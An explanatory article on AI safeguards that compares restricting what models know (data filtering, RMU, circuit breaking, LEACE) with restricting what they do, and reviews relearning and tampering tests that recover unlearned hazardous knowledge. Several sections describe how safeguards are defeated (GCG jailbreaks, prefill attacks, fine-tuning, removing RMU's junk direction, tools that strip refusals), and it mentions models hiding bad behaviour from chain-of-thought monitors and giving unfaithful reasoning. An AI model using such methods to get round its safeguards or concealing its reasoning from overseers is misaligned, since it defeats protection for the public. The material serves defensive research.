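# Restricting what an AI model can think versus restricting what it can do

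## What it means to restrict a model's thinking or its actions

Developers restrict AI models because people may use a capable model to do harm, and because the model may do harm without anyone asking. Some restrictions apply to what a model knows and how it reasons. For example, a developer keeps dangerous text out of the training data, tries to remove knowledge from the finished model, or reads the reasoning that the model writes down. Other restrictions apply to what the model does. A developer checks its answers before anyone sees them, withholds permissions, or runs it in a sandbox, which is a closed computing environment. "Thinking" here loosely means knowledge and reasoning together, whether or not a machine has a mind.

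Where a limit is placed affects when it works. A filter on answers works only while the developer runs the software around the model, but knowledge that a model never learned stays absent even when someone else runs the model, at least until somebody teaches it to the model.

### From training text to action

A language model is a large network of simple computing units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set those strengths. During pre-training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and change the model.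 Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of data, often with ratings from people, until it behaves like a useful assistant.

When someone types a question, the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers from it, called activations, which last only as long as the processing does. Many current models then write a chain of thought, in which they work towards an answer. The answer itself is just text. To act, a model writes a tool call, which is a request, such as to run code or open a web page, in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. An agent is a model that uses tools in this way over many steps to pursue a goal.

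Suppose a user asks how to make a human virus more lethal. A developer can limit what the model is able to say by filtering the relevant virology papers out of its data before training. After training, the developer can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from the weights, or can train the model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place. When the user sends the question, a separate program can block it before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the model's activations can be inspected with a probe, a simple classifier that looks for internal patterns associated with harmful content. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that probes add little delay and may catch problems that the text itself does not show, though developers generally have to retrain them for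 each new version of a model. Another program can read the chain of thought, and an output filter can stop the answer while the model is still producing it. If the model is an agent and tries to use a protein-design program, permissions determine whether the call goes through, the sandbox limits what the call can affect, and a person may have to approve it.

Restrictions applied during training can't distinguish between users or their purposes, because nobody has asked the model anything yet. The papers that would help an attacker also help a vaccine researcher, so filtering them out of the training data makes the model less useful to both. Later restrictions can depend on who is asking and why, but only if the model runs on machines that the developer controls.

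### Suppression and removal

A model that refuses the virus question may still hold the answer. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a cleverly worded prompt or further training can bring it back. After removal, anyone who wants the knowledge has to teach it to the model again. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, notes that suppression can work on the input, the internal state or the output, whereas methods that aim at removal typically change the weights.

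Removal sounds like deleting a row from a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain why it is nothing of the kind. Nobody can point to the place in the weights where one virology paper sits. A developer can delete the paper from the training data and train a new model, at great expense, but the new model may still produce something close to the paper's contents by generalising from everything else in the data. Their example is Spiderman: a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character and still end up with a model that draws something like him. (They use "suppression" more narrowly, for limits on outputs alone.)

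Suppression may be good enough for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, since users can only send prompts and the company can watch for those designed to get around the suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, describes three levels of unlearning. At the weakest level, the model stays silent about a subject under ordinary prompting, which protects against an attacker who can only send prompts. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not gone. At the strongest level, "true forgetting", the model behaves like one that was never trained on the data. According to the survey, this should protect against every attacker, including one with the weights.

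That expectation looks too strong given an experiment by Glarou and Jaggi (2026) in *DETER*. They trained language models from scratch, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, acting as an attacker, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical literature, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest filtered model, with about a billion weights, needed roughly 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to reach that level. When they also applied RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts knowledge in a finished model, it needed about 150,000. In another version, they followed every 50 ordinary pre-training steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. That version needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times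 as many as with filtering alone.

Filtering is as close to removal as developers usually get, yet the method that beat it is called suppression. A defender therefore learns less from a method's label than from how much training it takes to recover the knowledge. The billion-weight model was pre-trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or some 20 billion in total, and the attack on its best-defended version used only around 0.01% of that total. Measuring recovery by how well the model predicts PubMed text probably overstates the attacker's success somewhat, since part of the improvement comes from picking up the text's style. On sets of medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of the longest attack that Glarou and Jaggi ran.

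This matters most once someone else holds the weights, because that person can fine-tune the model unobserved as often as they like. Developers cannot recall weights after publishing them. Theft would also put weights beyond the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, although it reports no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

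### Five sources of harm

Judging a restriction requires a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause harm, what access they have and what they are after. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, sorts risks largely by which party has bad intent. The user has bad intent in misuse, the AI system does in misalignment, and no one does in mistakes. A fourth category, structural risks, covers those that arise among many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault.

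The restriction that helps against a hostile person depends on their access to the model as well as their intent. Someone with the weights faces quite different obstacles from someone with a chat window, even if both want the same thing. This section therefore divides hostile people by their access. It leaves structural risks aside, since by definition no limit on a single system would have prevented them. That gives five sources of harm.

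| Source of harm | Access | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A user who seeks harmful help through a company's service | Prompts only; the company keeps the weights and can monitor use | The user obtains instructions or code that the developer meant to withhold |
| A person who holds the weights | Complete; the person can retrain the model in private | The person strips out safeguards, then uses or republishes the result |
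| An outsider who plants instructions in what an agent reads | A web page, email or file that the agent will open | The agent carries out the outsider's wishes with its user's permissions |
| A model that pursues a goal nobody gave it | Whatever tools and permissions the model has | The model acts against its developer's intent |
| Ordinary operator error | Whatever the operator has granted | Nobody means harm, but an agent with too much permission or too little information causes damage |

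A company can identify and respond to people who misuse its model only if it hosts the model, so it can't do this when someone runs the weights themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on more than 100 researchers and officials, describes how Anthropic identified and responded to people who were using its Claude models to automate cyberattacks in 2025. It also reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse from their models, and that others were about to release similarly capable models with open weights and without effective safeguards.

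Removing knowledge from a model would hardly help against planted instructions, known as prompt injection, since an email that tells an agent to forward its user's files calls for no dangerous expertise. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in conventional software, but the article argues that they cannot fix it in language models and advises them to limit the damage a confused model can do.

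Shah and colleagues attribute harm to a model's own goal only if the system causes it "knowingly", but they use the word broadly enough to include an instinctive bias left over from training. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line without knowing that it needs maintenance. No filter on dangerous subjects would catch the error of an operator who connects such an agent to the grid without telling it about the line.

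### Capability control as a separate goal

Most developers treat these limits as part of alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what people intend. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that capability control should instead be a separate goal. They define it as setting and enforcing boundaries on a model's behaviour so that nobody, honest or hostile, can draw out a forbidden capability. Alignment depends on context, since an explanation that suits a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would apply regardless of context, so detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits to everyone.

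Siddiqui and colleagues place such controls at three levels. At the data level, developers filter the training text, select it carefully from the start, or generate it artificially. They must find almost every document that contributes to the unwanted capability, and if the capability survives, they must train the model again. At the learning level, developers change the weights or activations through refusal training, human feedback, unlearning, or training against simulated attackers. These methods can start from an incomplete set of examples, but further fine-tuning can reverse them. The system level covers everything around the running model, including written instructions to it, filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and rules about the flow of information. Such a rule might bar an agent from a bank account once untrusted text has influenced its request. Siddiqui and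 colleagues think firm guarantees may be possible only at this level, provided that someone has labelled the untrusted text correctly. However, a person who runs the weights at home can leave out all of these system-level controls. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want developers to use all three levels together.

These levels do not line up neatly with the division between thinking and acting. Refusal training changes the weights, yet it mostly limits what the model says. Chain-of-thought monitoring lies between the two approaches. Siddiqui and colleagues class it as a system-level measure, which makes sense in engineering terms, since the monitor runs after deployment, outside the weights, and can hold back an answer. But it works by reading the model's reasoning, and it removes none of that reasoning or the knowledge behind it. If a model works out a harmful plan, the monitor lets an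 observer learn of it before the model acts. This works only as far as the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer. The *Singapore Consensus* describes models that presented an answer as the result of a logical argument when they had taken it from a hint. Monitoring can also become a restriction on thinking if a developer trains the model on the monitor's verdicts, and Shah and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

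### Two objections

Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections to their position. The first is that a fully aligned model would need no such limits because it would decline to do harm. They reply that attackers exploit alignment's sensitivity to context. This reply is fair even for a model with excellent values, since the model still cannot check whether someone who claims to be a vaccine researcher is one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, go further and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. Conversely, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control, but adds that researchers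 dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable one.

The reply is weaker on lost performance. Siddiqui and colleagues say that spreading the burden over three levels would reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of performance that comes with safety training. They conjecture that capability control causes most of this loss, citing the fact that safety-trained models refuse too many harmless requests. Developers also find it hard to ignore context. The Frontier Model Forum describes giving verified medical researchers a version of a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, which is sensible but makes an exception to an absolute rule.

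The second objection is that removal is futile because nobody can remove dangerous knowledge without damaging the useful knowledge entangled with it. The results in Glarou and Jaggi only partly support this. In their billion-weight model, suppressing medical knowledge raised the error measure by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on questions in the neighbouring subject of biology, and 0.16 on general questions. A separate problem is that removed knowledge can return without any change to the weights. A user can paste a paper into the prompt, and a model may use the harmless pieces that remain to reassemble what a developer removed.

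Siddiqui and colleagues concede that removal is imperfect but argue that making a capability harder to get at is still worthwhile, because most attackers have limited resources. This holds when each attacker must do the work themselves. With open weights, one person can do it and everyone else can download the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had stripped out the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies that make such models easy to run on home computers. After a tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command in late 2025, the output of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. These makers were undoing refusals, the easiest kind of suppression to defeat, so the count is evidence of how fast a broken safeguard spreads but not of how hard a better one is to break. Someone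 restoring filtered knowledge would also need the right text to train on, and for weapons that may be harder to find than PubMed articles.

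## RMU: disrupting knowledge in a trained model

Refusals are easy to remove from a model because the knowledge behind them is intact. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Glarou and Jaggi combined with data filtering, is meant to disrupt the knowledge itself. It is a short round of further training that scrambles a model's activations on text about a dangerous subject and leaves them nearly unchanged on other text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with a test of hazardous knowledge, and researchers still compare newer methods against RMU.

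### How the training works

RMU needs two collections of text, a forget set representing the knowledge to disrupt and a retain set representing everything else. For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers from which experts had written their test questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept those that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive hacking detail. They had gathered harmless biology and programming text for the retain set, but Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, worked better, because training on text too similar to the forget set tends to restore the knowledge RMU is meant to disrupt.

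A language model works in layers. Each layer computes a list of activations for every token and passes it to the next. Li and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, train a second copy, and compare the two at one fairly early layer (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights). Before training starts they draw a random direction, which then stays fixed. On forget text, training pushes the activations at the chosen layer towards a distant point in that direction. On retain text, it holds them near the frozen copy's values. Training minimises this quantity, the loss:

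L = average over forget tokens of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖²

For a token t, h(t) is the list of activations from the frozen copy, and h′(t) is the list from the copy being trained. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, and the target is u multiplied by c. Double bars stand for length, so each term is a squared distance. The number α sets the weight of a change on harmless text relative to a change on hazardous text.

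RMU changes only the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it, and a few hundred training steps are enough. Li and colleagues alternate training steps between biology and cybersecurity to disrupt knowledge of both.

Experiments on CUT, an earlier version of the method, help explain why a random direction works. CUT steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations larger and that the direction hardly mattered. They attribute this effect to later layers having trouble processing such large activations.

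### An example with two activations

Suppose the chosen layer had two activations per token instead of thousands. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). In the frozen copy, the word "virulence" in a forget text has activations (2, −1), and the word "harvest" in a retain text has activations (3, 1).

At the start the two copies are identical, so the retain term is zero. The forget term is (2 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 16 + 81 = 97. After some training, "virulence" has moved to (5, 7). Its forget term is now 1 + 1 = 2, and its vector has grown in length from about 2.2 to 8.6. "Harvest" has drifted to (3.1, 1), a squared distance of 0.01 from where it started. With α at 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, this drift adds 12 to the loss, for a total of 14.

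If "harvest" had moved by a full unit, the retain term alone would have been 1,200, far more than the 95 gained on "virulence". Training therefore favours weight changes that greatly affect dangerous text but barely affect ordinary text.

### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues tested the method with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of questions about weapons that they could safely publish. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

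The WMDP questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge, so the benchmark is a proxy and could be a poor one. Li and colleagues checked this using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. A low WMDP score is therefore decent evidence that a model lacks the relevant facts, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, since a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

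The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU on biology and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage. The general knowledge scores come from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that includes a virology section.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge | Virology section |
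|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

These were strong results for early 2024. SCRUB, the best of three older methods at lowering Zephyr-7B's biology score, brought it down only to 43.8% and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. Its score on a chat test fell from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 under RMU. However, RMU did a good deal of damage near its target that the overall exam scores don't show. Yi-34B's college biology score fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%, but its computer security score fell from 84% to 46% and its virology score dropped below chance, so it would have been useless to a student revising for a virology exam.

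### Junk in the activations

Li and colleagues also tried to get the knowledge back out. They ran GCG, an automated search for a string of nonsense characters that makes a model comply, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG broke the original model's refusals in under 50 steps. The RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one specialised chip. They also trained linear probes to read the right answers to WMDP questions from the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than guessing.

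*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from a 2024 research programme, reports that on hazardous prompts the RMU version of Zephyr-7B adds a large "junk" vector to its activations at the layer where training applied the loss, which disrupts the later layers. The researchers estimated the junk direction by subtracting the original model's activations from the RMU model's, then stopped the RMU model from adding anything to its activations in that direction. The model began to answer in proper sentences again and regained about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

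The probes probably missed this because they read activations that the junk had already disrupted. The model may never have computed the answer, even though the weights that compute it were still there. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning add substantial new information to the model, which makes it hard to tell recovery from fresh learning. This experiment avoids that problem because blocking one direction teaches the model no biology, so most of the lost biology score must have been due to suppressed knowledge.

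Some of the damage did go deeper. When asked about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular drug, the original model had named one, but the repaired model wrote fluently that none was known. The note speculates that RMU had turned components that once handled the subject into sources of junk, but preliminary tests were inconclusive.

The technique is limited as an attack because the researchers found the junk direction by comparing the RMU model with the original, and anyone who has the original doesn't need to repair the copy. In a comment under the note, one of RMU's developers wrote that RMU was designed mainly for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Such a company can apply RMU after a customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result.

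### Twelve methods on the same model

Low test scores after RMU could mean that a model has lost specific knowledge or that it has stopped making sense. Multiple-choice questions cannot distinguish the two, so Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) also had models answer in their own words. Their study, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (first released in 2025 and since revised for a conference), applied twelve unlearning methods to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using biosecurity text as the forget set.

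The unlearning methods fall into three families. Some, such as NPO (negative preference optimisation), push the model's predictions on text it is meant to forget away from the original model's predictions. Others, including RMU, disturb the model's activations. The rest train the model to decline questions on the subject, for instance by answering "I don't know".

The NPO and RMU models scored almost the same on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, with 28% and 27% correct. When the models wrote free-text answers instead, a separate model judged that the correct fact appeared in 70% of the original model's answers, 16% of the RMU model's and 2% of the NPO model's. However, the NPO model answered a question about virus synthesis by repeating a single meaningless string, and it did much worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues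 ranked RMU best of the twelve methods for forgetting and general usefulness combined.

In their robustness tests, methods that disturb activations, such as RMU, were generally easier to jailbreak than methods like NPO. The tests used a stronger version of the GCG search that had failed against Yi-34B in 2024, and they are stronger evidence than Li and colleagues' result, which rested on two prompts. Part of NPO's advantage may be spurious, though, because Fan and colleagues suspect that a model with damaged language is harder to get any answer from. Compressing the RMU model to four bits per weight did not restore the knowledge, and the model still answered only 26% of WMDP questions correctly.

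### Circuit breaking

RMU's target is awkward to set. The distance c was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the other two models, and somebody had to find those values by trial and error. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the random target. Their method, representation rerouting, requires only that the activations on harmful text end up at right angles to the original ones. In place of RMU's forget term it uses

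max(0, cos(h′, h))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the new and old activations. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, or orthogonal. In the earlier example, "virulence" started at (2, −1). Moving it to (1, 2) brings the loss to zero, because 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. The length of the vector makes no difference, and turning it beyond a right angle earns nothing more. A second term holds activations steady on harmless text, as in RMU.

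RMU's forget set covers a subject, whereas circuit breaking trains on examples of a model giving harmful answers. Zou and colleagues deleted the users' requests from these examples because a request would trigger the model's existing refusals, and training would never reach the activations behind the harmful answers. They reason that jailbreaks come in endless forms but must all lead the model through a similar internal state to produce the harmful answer, so a developer who disrupts that state does not have to foresee each jailbreak.

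Circuit breaking reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8% in tests with a range of attacks that were not used in training. The model's chat score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. In one attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. This worked 84.9% of the time against the original model and 3.3% against the altered one. Like refusal training, circuit breaking changes the model itself but is aimed at what the model says, and it does not remove everything the model knows. When Fan and colleagues used it for unlearning, 18% of the model's free-text answers still contained the correct fact, about the same as with RMU.

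### Linear concept erasure

Neither method comes with a guarantee. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) offers one for the narrower task of removing a labelled concept, such as grammatical gender, from a model's activations. It rests on a theorem about linear classifiers, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. These classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at the label if and only if the average activations are the same for the examples under every label.

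The guarantee covers any convex measure of error, including the standard one for training classifiers. A measure is convex if the error of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate errors. Replacing each text's activations with its group's average therefore cannot raise a linear classifier's expected error. If all the groups share one average, every text then has the same activations, and the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

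LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a list of activations and μ is their average over all texts. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from x.

Suppose two hazardous texts have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two harmless texts are both at (−1, 0). The groups' averages differ only in the first number, so LEACE sets it to zero everywhere. This moves the hazardous texts to (0, 3) and (0, −3) and the harmless ones to (0, 0). Both groups now average (0, 0), as the theorem requires, but checking whether the second number is far from zero still separates them. That rule is nonlinear, but so are the later layers of a neural network. Even a linear rule that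 labels a text hazardous when its second number exceeds 2 gets three of the four right. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex measures of error, and counting correct answers is not one.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that for a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, and that the guarantee applies to the data as a whole. Hazardous and harmless texts could have the same average overall and still differ clearly among texts about influenza. Networks seem to store many features in linear form, so a linear method like LEACE may work well in practice, especially when a developer applies it at every layer. But its tests concerned gender and parts of speech, and a model that cannot identify a text as virology might still retain much of its knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues remark that methods for erasing broad concepts "have not been proven to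 eliminate scientific knowledge" of the kind that helps attackers.

### Dual use and recombination

A deeper objection is that dangerous knowledge may have no definite boundary that any of these methods could target. Bogen and colleagues trace unlearning research back to European privacy law, under which a person can ask a company to delete a definite set of records, their own data. Knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule is instead a pattern that a model can pick up from many harmless documents, and they see no obvious way to turn the open-ended aim of removing it into a task for an algorithm. Controlling a model's outputs does not solve the problem either, because a developer cannot control what people do with an answer.

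*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge from capability. A fact can be fairly local, but a capability comes from combining many facts and skills, most of them harmless. A model that has forgotten how an exploit works might reconstruct it from ordinary programming concepts. The paper also discusses the problem of dual-use knowledge, which helps defenders as well as attackers. It adds a less familiar worry, that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to notice when it is writing one into its own code.

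The evidence for dual-use damage, including RMU's virology scores, is solid. Recombination is harder to judge, because Barez and colleagues argue for it mainly from the nature of capabilities. The 122 withheld questions are slight evidence against it, since the models did not work out the sensitive answers from what remained. However, those questions tested recall, and the models answered without a long chain of thought. Better reasoning should make recombination easier. RMU may offer some protection that deleting documents does not, because it disrupts activations on any text resembling the forget set, including text the model writes itself. A chain of thought about virology might therefore break down before it reached an answer, but this prediction is based only on how the method works and needs testing.

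### Raising the attacker's cost

Li and colleagues present unlearning as one part of a larger defence. To address the dual-use problem, they suggest giving everyday users the unlearned model and letting security professionals and virology researchers apply for the original, an arrangement similar to the verified access that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The company then has to check who its customers are and what they intend, which is difficult. Bogen and colleagues, though sceptical, accept that unlearning can bring limited benefits.

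Siddiqui and colleagues argue that an imperfect barrier is still worthwhile, but for RMU this holds mainly when the attacker has only a chat window. The model gives that attacker gibberish on the subject, and the company may notice attempts to get around the unlearning. RMU adds little difficulty for someone who has the weights. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its score, and they excluded attackers with the weights from RMU's threat model.

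## Relearning tests: is the knowledge gone or hidden?

When fine-tuning on the forget set restores an RMU model's score, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it again. To tell the two apart, a tester needs an attack that can recover knowledge without teaching it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such an attack, in which they fine-tune the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on the others.

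### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine another world in which it dates from 1949, and a model that went through training and unlearning there. If unlearning removes the fact completely, nothing in the final weights indicates which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

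Here Y is the answer to the question, θ is the weights after training, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess, because a model with a rough sense of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago without having learned anything about the organisation.

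Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so the test estimates it with an attack. The tester collects independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest, and makes the model unlearn them all. The tester then randomly splits the facts into a training set, T, and a held-out set, V, fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and measures its accuracy on V. If unlearning only trained the model to answer badly on the subject, fine-tuning on T should reverse that for V too. If unlearning removed the facts, fine-tuning on T should not help the model answer questions about V, because the facts in T give no information about those in V.

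In the experiments, T had 628 questions and V had 157. Unlearning used plain sentences that stated the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by making the model worse at handling one format.

Suppose, for example, that the original model answers 110 of the 157 held-out questions correctly after fine-tuning on T. The unlearned model answers 45 correctly before this fine-tuning, not much better than the 39 expected from guessing among four options, and 97 afterward. The recovery rate is 97 ÷ 110, or 88%.

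Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% for every method they tried on facts from pre-training, provided that the method reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The recovery rate is the model's held-out accuracy after retraining, as a percentage of the original model's held-out accuracy after the same retraining. It includes lucky guesses, so it overstates the share of lost facts that came back. In the example, a model with nothing left to recover would still get about 39 questions right and score 35%. Counting only the correct answers above the guessing level, the recovery is 58 out of 71, or 82%, so most of the knowledge was still there.

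The methods were RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's error on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set) and fine-tuning on false answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the MMLU exam, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought most of the dates back. This suggests that the need to spare the rest of the model does not explain why these methods fail.

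### Checking the test itself

Deeb and Roger tested whether T reveals answers to V. They invented names and birth years, then took a model that had never seen them and trained it only on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, fairly close to guessing.

They also hid facts deliberately. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the invented birthdays, until the model got 98% right. Then they ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the facts intact in the first. The model had to forget some people's birthdays and remember others, so suppressing all birthdays wouldn't work. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and was 82% on the others. Retraining on T raised accuracy on V to 83%.

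When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%, about what guessing would produce. Those two methods may have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They have only one dataset of this kind, but it suggests that benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them make unlearning look better than it is.

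A little related training could plausibly restore connected knowledge even after it has been removed, so the test may be too harsh for that kind of knowledge. But when facts are independent, training on some of them gives no information about the others. If the model then recovers a missing year, such as 1948, the information was still in its weights.

The test can also be too lenient. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might recover only the facts in T, and the method would pass with the rest still in the model. Skills are even harder to test, since nobody can divide the ability to write code into independent facts. The test is therefore little help in judging whether a model can plan an experiment, which may matter more for weapons than whether it remembers a date.

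### Tampering as a stricter evaluation

Many developers test unlearned models only with prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with attacks on a model's activations and weights. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They ran five prompt-based attacks and six tampering attacks on each model. Two of the tampering attacks disturb the activations, and one deletes the model's less important weights. The other three fine-tune the model, two on biology papers and one on harmless Wikipedia articles.

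For five of the methods, the table gives the percentage of WMDP's biology questions that the best version answered correctly. ELM trains a model to predict text as if it didn't know the subject. RepNoise and TAR are meant to withstand fine-tuning. RepNoise adds noise to the model's activations on harmful text, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | General knowledge (MMLU) |
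|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 |

Testing representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking method, with prompts alone can be misleading. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by two percentage points, so a developer who stopped there would think the knowledge was almost gone. Tampering raised it by 40 points. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a chat test where the original scored 7.8.

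Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Feng and colleagues warn that a test may teach the model new information, and this concern applies more here than to the held-out-facts test because biology papers may contain some of the answers. Still, one step on 64 examples can hardly teach a model hundreds of answers, so most of the one-step gain must come from knowledge the model already had.

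Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles avoids the problem almost entirely because they contain very little hazardous biology. Che and colleagues found that models which regained more knowledge after this harmless training also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. When they grouped the attacks statistically, fine-tuning on Wikipedia fell in with the simpler prompt attacks rather than with fine-tuning on biology papers. Harmless training seems to weaken the suppression of hazardous knowledge without adding much to that knowledge. The same articles had also served as the retain set, so unlearning had already trained the models to behave normally on this kind of text, yet more training on it was still enough to disrupt the unlearning.

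*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task accidentally undid unlearning. If a company lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, a customer who only wants a better assistant for invoices could therefore bring back the suppressed biology knowledge.

Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests even for models whose weights will stay private. Nobody can try every prompt, so failed prompt attacks give only a lower limit on what some future prompt might extract. Tampering can serve as a deliberate overload, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, it also did at least as well as a private attack that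 the UK AI Security Institute ran and that most of the researchers knew nothing about.

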